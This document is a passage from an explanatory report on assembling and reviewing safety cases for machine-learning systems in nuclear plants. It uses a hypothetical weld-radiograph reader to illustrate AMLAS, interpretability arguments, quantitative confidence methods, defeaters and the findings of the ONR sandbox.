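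In a stricter design, the model would only choose a numbered passage from the procedure, and conventional software would display it with its heading and exceptions. The model could still choose the wrong passage, but it could not invent a limit. The plant could test these choices much as it tests the weld model. If the model chose the right passage for all of 299 representative questions, that would support a claim that its error rate is below 1%. The system also needs a "no passage found" option, and the test should include questions that the procedure does not answer.

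The plant should run this test with its whole document collection. In Sánchez's experiment, every model was 4 to 18 percentage points less accurate when it had to search the full collection. A model could also use an old version of a procedure by mistake, so the software should remove old versions before the model searches.

Inspection reports contain free text, so a person has to approve the model's draft. The plant can reduce the reviewer's work by having conventional software fill in the weld number, film density and measured flaw size, and having the model write only the description. The reviewer should see the source of each claim beside it.

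The MHRA warns that people may check less carefully as they get used to a reliable system, and suggests tracking review times and edits. If the average review falls from four minutes to 40 seconds and reviewers make corrections less often, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The plant can find out by adding deliberate errors to some reports, as it does with known defective films, provided it removes any that the reviewers miss before the reports go out.

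## Assembling the safety case and reviewing it

The weld plant now has test results, explanations, calibration plots, reading trials and monitoring plans, each in a separate report. A reviewer has to decide whether, taken together, they show that the system is safe. In the safety case, the plant's engineers state which claim each result is meant to support and explain why it supports that claim.

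A perfect result on 299 test films, for instance, supports a 1% miss rate in the workshop only if the workshop's films resemble the test films. (All the plant's numbers in this section are invented.) That resemblance needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of the welders, steels and X-ray sources behind the two sets of films. If the engineers don't state this assumption, a reviewer may not think to check it.

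Many teams draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and the strategy that links them.

### The AMLAS method

The sandbox partners also held a session on AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers an ML component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with an argument pattern that the team fills in with its own evidence.

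1. **Scoping.** The team works out how a wrong output could contribute to a hazard, and what the component must therefore achieve within the whole system. Other safeguards can reduce what the team has to demand of the model.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns that role into something measurable. For a car, "identify pedestrians near the crossing" might become a limit on how far the box around a pedestrian can exceed the smallest one that fits. There must always be requirements for performance and robustness. Interpretability becomes a safety requirement only if the team can link it to a safety outcome.
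3. **Data.** The team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then checks the data against this. In one example, 93.6% of the training data for a kidney-failure model came from men. In another, a model for eye disease made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.
4. **Learning.** Developers choose a type of model, train candidates, compare them on an internal test set and log the reasons for each decision.
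5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers check every requirement on data that the developers have never seen. They choose this data to break the model, so it should include difficult conditions that rarely occur together.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model, tests the whole system in realistic scenarios, and shows that the system can detect and tolerate the errors it expects. It can first run the model in the background while the existing process continues.

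The weld plant could run such a background trial for a year, with the radiographer still reading all 20,000 films. The plant would then know how often the model disagrees with the radiographer before anyone relies on it.

AMLAS covers only the ML component. It assumes that the requirements passed down from the wider system are right and leaves the system's safety case to prove this. It also gives little detail on how to show that performance will last in operation, so it helps more with the sandbox's first two claims than with the third. It focuses mainly on models that learn once from labelled examples. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an outside supplier may update a language model without the user's control, so the user cannot freeze the version that the safety case describes.

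*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a vehicle system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The process produces 34 items of evidence, which shows reviewers how much paperwork even a small component needs. The AMLAS pattern leads to the limited claim that the ML component meets its assigned safety requirements in a defined environment. SMIRK is a research demonstrator that runs in a simulator under narrow conditions, so its safety case would not justify using the component on a public road.

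### Arguing that a model is interpretable enough

A team that does set an interpretability requirement has to show that it has met it. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a pattern for this. The team claims that the model is sufficiently interpretable in a stated context, then supports that with three narrower claims:

- **Right method.** The explanation gives the kind of understanding that people need, and is faithful enough to the model.
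- **Right context.** It reaches the right audience, at the right time, in the setting where they work.
- **Right format.** The audience can understand it.

The weld plant would have to complete this pattern separately for each audience. Its developers need to know before release what the model relies on in general, and the evidence would come from altering films and rerunning the model on them. A radiographer needs to know which mark triggered a flag, and should see this after recording a first judgement. The evidence would be a reading trial in which some of the model's outputs are wrong. An investigator needs the reason for one decision, perhaps years later, so the plant must show that it can rerun the same version of the model on the stored film.

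Ward and Habli illustrate the pattern with a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. The claim is that clinicians can follow the system's overall logic because they also identify tissues before diagnosing. Nobody claims that either network is interpretable. In the clinic, the system shows the map alongside each diagnosis, in a form that clinicians already know.

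Ward and Habli consider this explanation faithful by definition, since the system does work in these two steps. That is too generous if clinicians take the map to be the reason for the diagnosis, because the second network could respond to details of the map that mean nothing to a clinician, much as concept scores can carry hidden information. The team would need to edit the map and check that the diagnosis changes as a clinician would expect.

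Even a complete interpretability argument supports only part of a safety case. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods are valuable for assurance but cannot assure safety by themselves.

### The weld reader's case

The plant's top claim is that, for the stated welds and equipment, no more than 0.2 defects a year will get past both the radiographic and the ultrasonic inspection. The table breaks the sandbox's three claims into seven smaller ones.

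| Claim | Rests on | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirements are sufficient:** a 1% miss rate is strict enough | System | Calculation from the limit of 0.2 defects | Ultrasound catches 90% of the model's misses | Both inspections miss the same defects |
| **Requirements are sufficient:** they cover every flaw and condition that matters | System | Defect records; review by welding engineers | Future defects resemble past ones | A new steel brings a new kind of flaw |
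| **Met at first:** the model misses at most 1% of defects | Model | 499 confirmed defective films; a threshold rule fixed in advance | New films resemble those 499 | Most of the 499 came from two welders |
| **Met at first:** the model judges the weld and not the markings | Model | Tests with letters covered or swapped; films from an outside workshop | The team looked for the shortcuts that matter | A shortcut that nobody listed |
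| **Met at first:** the radiographer confirms the defects that the model flags | System | Reading trials that include wrong outputs | People read as carefully at work as in trials | A backlog leads to hurried reading |
| **Stay met:** the plant will notice a harmful change | System | Equipment checks; drift tests; inspection of cleared welds | The change affects something the plant tracks | A slow change hides only faint cracks |
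| **Stay met:** a retrained model is as safe as the old one | Model | New defective films; pass marks fixed in advance | Those films would reveal any new errors | A new error affects only a rare crack |

The assumption about ultrasound matters most. If ultrasound catches only half of the defects the model misses, one defect a year will get past both inspections, which is five times the limit. The plant would then need a stricter miss rate for the model or a different second inspection, because better explanations or calibration would not fix the problem.

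The doubt about the two welders is easier to deal with. The developers can report results for each welder and add films from the others. If the model does equally well for every welder, there is much less reason for doubt. If not, the plant can refer every film of the other welders' work until it has enough evidence.

Explanations mainly support the claim about markings. The 1% claim does not need calibrated scores, which matter only if the radiographer's screen shows a probability or the plant sets its threshold by comparing costs. A safety case that devotes most of its pages to explanations and calibration could leave its most important claims almost unsupported.

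Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) gives another reason to examine the surrounding system. It rates the risk of an AI component by how much a failure would affect safety and whether anyone could detect it. A component whose failure could significantly affect safety is rated medium risk if the failure is detectable and high risk if it is not. A cracked weld marked "cleared" looks like any other cleared weld, so the plant should assume that nobody will notice the error. Adelard also warns that a safety case cannot assume operators will step in, because some wrong outputs look plausible to them.

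### Confidence in an output and confidence in the argument

A model's confidence score applies to one film, but a reviewer also needs to know how far to trust the argument as a whole. If the plant replaces its digitiser without telling anyone, the model may go on giving most films a score of 0.001, even though the argument that those scores mean anything no longer holds.

Doubt about the argument also adds to the plant's risk. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the model misses no more than 1% of defects, but thinks the miss rate could be 10% if the argument is wrong. The expected number of missed defects could then be as high as

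$$0.95\times2+0.05\times20=2.9\text{ a year}$$

Ultrasound would let 0.29 of these through, which is over the limit of 0.2. To allow for the assessor's doubt, the plant would need to show a miss rate of about 0.5% instead of 1%.

The assessor's 95% also has to allow for wrong labels and a changed workshop, which the 95% confidence level of a test does not.

### Putting a number on the argument

Researchers have tried since the 1990s to calculate confidence in an argument from confidence in its parts. A simple method is to add up the doubts. If the plant's top claim needs all seven smaller claims and the assessor has a 5% doubt about each, the total doubt is at most 35%, so confidence in the top claim is at least 65%, even if the doubts are connected. If they are independent, confidence is about 70%.

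Other methods use networks of conditional probabilities, or theories that treat ignorance separately from disbelief. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods in a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), also published as a journal article in 2017. Nine of the twelve gave implausible results in some cases. Only two came with any empirical assessment. The methods' inventors had usually just worked through an example and obtained a reasonable-looking answer.

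One of the twelve methods can give high confidence in an argument that has failed, because it calculates confidence in a claim as a weighted average of confidence in its parts. If the assessor is 99% sure of six of the plant's claims but knows that the seventh is false, the average with equal weights is still 85%. Adding up the doubts avoids this error, because complete doubt about one essential claim leaves no guaranteed confidence in the top claim.

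Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method might still beat the alternatives on average, but say that only controlled experiments or historical studies could show this. Until such evidence exists, they advise against relying even partly on these numbers to approve a critical system.

Work in 2026 has made the calculations more complete. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give every claim, assumption and piece of evidence three values that add up to 1. With r observations in favour of a claim and s against, these are usually

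$$\text{belief}=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad \text{disbelief}=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad \text{uncertainty}=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Four observations for a claim and four against it give a belief of 0.4, a disbelief of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With no observations, the uncertainty is 1. A single probability might be 50% in both cases, which would hide the difference between conflicting evidence and none.

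They also require a separate judgement about each step in the reasoning. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the model's miss rate on films like those in the test is at most 1%. If so, there is a 90% chance that the same is true in the workshop, and if not, a 20% chance. Leaving uncertainty aside, confidence in the workshop claim is

$$0.95\times0.90+0.05\times0.20=0.865$$

Even a perfect test could not raise this figure above 90%, because the remaining doubt is about whether the workshop resembles the test. The calculation therefore shows that the plant should collect workshop films instead of repeating the test. But the 90% is somebody's judgement, and the calculation cannot make it more accurate.

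*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates how much work three such methods take. An argument with about 350 elements, typical of published cases, would take an estimated 390 to 735 decisions and 13 to 26 hours if software filled in sensible defaults. Without defaults, the method that was quickest on average would need over 10,000 decisions.

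These hours are probably too low, because they allow an average of five minutes to judge each piece of evidence, and a report on 299 weld films would take far longer. But a careful reviewer has to read that report anyway, so the bigger obstacle is still the lack of evidence that the resulting number is right.

### Recording and answering doubts

Teams can also write down every reason why the argument might be wrong. Each reason is called a defeater, and the team deals with it by answering it with evidence, changing the system so that it no longer applies, or accepting it openly as a residual doubt. Eliminative argumentation uses this method, as does part of Assurance 2.0, a newer approach to building safety cases.

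For the weld plant, one defeater is that ultrasound may miss the same defects as the model. The team could answer it by testing ultrasound on 29 deliberately made flaws that the model missed and showing that it finds them all. But deliberately made flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The plant might accept this as a residual doubt for the first few years, while recording every natural defect that the model misses and whether ultrasound finds it.

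Published safety cases contain many doubts. According to Diemert and Weber, the case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage has 146 claims, 105 defeaters and nine residual doubts. The case for a medical ventilator has 113 claims, 81 defeaters and 37 residual doubts. The ventilator case is not necessarily weaker, since its authors may have been more candid.

This method can also fail if a team fills its case with doubts that are easy to answer and leaves out the difficult one, so people outside the team should add their own. The number of answered doubts doesn't measure safety either, because one unanswered doubt may matter more than a hundred answered ones. But a reviewer can judge the answer to a written doubt much more easily than a weight inside a calculation.

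NCC Group (2024), Adelard's parent company, describes adding up the doubts in Assurance 2.0 as a way to explore options, but the verdict comes from an evaluator, who signs a statement that the system is or is not adequately safe. This division seems right because the plant can use numbers to find the weakest part of its argument while a named person remains responsible for the decision.

### What the sandbox found about safety cases

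ONR found no fundamental reason why the weld or waste proposals would be incompatible with existing nuclear regulation, but it based this finding on limited information. Whether either system could meet its safety requirements would depend on the detailed design.

The dutyholder has to compare the AI system with the alternatives over its whole life. This is difficult because there is little operating experience, and because incomplete requirements leave a risk assessment without a clear reference point. In one of the waste proposals, a model would pick out particular items for separate treatment. The existing manual process makes no sorting errors, whereas the model's detection performance is about 80%. A separate gamma detector would check the items the model picks out, but would not by itself recover the ones it misses. To get the hoped-for benefit of faster sorting, the developers would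 first have to improve the model's accuracy to match the manual process or add another check.

Human baselines can also be weaker than they look. Lee and colleagues note that developers often compare AI with people or systems that nobody formally certified. The weld plant should test its radiographers on the same films as its model before claiming that the model is as good as a radiographer.

A supplier may refuse to share training data or test details on intellectual property grounds, but the dutyholder remains legally accountable. The plant should therefore agree with the supplier on access to evidence and notice of changes before it buys the model. It also needs staff who understand both machine learning and welding well enough to challenge what the supplier provides.

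ONR suggests starting with strict controls, which the operator can relax as evidence builds up. The weld plant could begin by having the radiographer read every cleared film, and move to sampling only after the model had met a standard set in advance. ONR also says that not every change needs complete revalidation, so the safety case should state how the plant will decide how much revalidation each change needs. Cleaning the digitiser, for example, might need only a few test films.

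### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can save time by starting with questions that could sink the whole case:

1. What does the case claim, and for which welds, equipment and version of the model? Does the plant actually use these?
2. If the model clears a cracked weld, what happens next? Follow that weld through every later safeguard.
3. Where did the performance target come from, and did the team set it before seeing any results?
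4. What shows that the later safeguards catch the model's own mistakes, and not just defects in general?
5. Where did the test films come from, who confirmed the labels, and how often has anyone used those films before?
6. What are the results for the most dangerous flaw and the worst combination of conditions, and how many films are behind each?
7. Which shortcuts did the developers look for, and what happened when they changed the films directly?
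8. How well do the scores match real outcomes at a site that supplied no training or calibration data?
9. How often did operators correct the model when it was wrong?
10. What would make the plant stop using the model, how soon would it find out, and who would decide?
11. Which doubts remain, and who accepted them?

The reviewer should also trace one important number back to the original films. If the plant cannot list the films behind its 1% miss rate, the rest of the argument hardly matters.

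### Signs of a weak case

- **Saliency maps offered as proof.** Look for an experiment in which the developers removed or altered what the maps highlight.
- **Calibration measured on data much like the training data.** A neat reliability diagram from the same workshop and digitiser says little about the next one.
- **One average accuracy.** A model that clears every film at the plant is 99% accurate.
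- **A person named as the safeguard, without test results.** "A qualified radiographer reviews the output" describes a procedure. The case should report how many of the model's errors radiographers caught, and how many cleared films they will actually see.
- **No remaining doubts.** Every real system has some, so their absence suggests that nobody looked hard or that someone removed them before the review.
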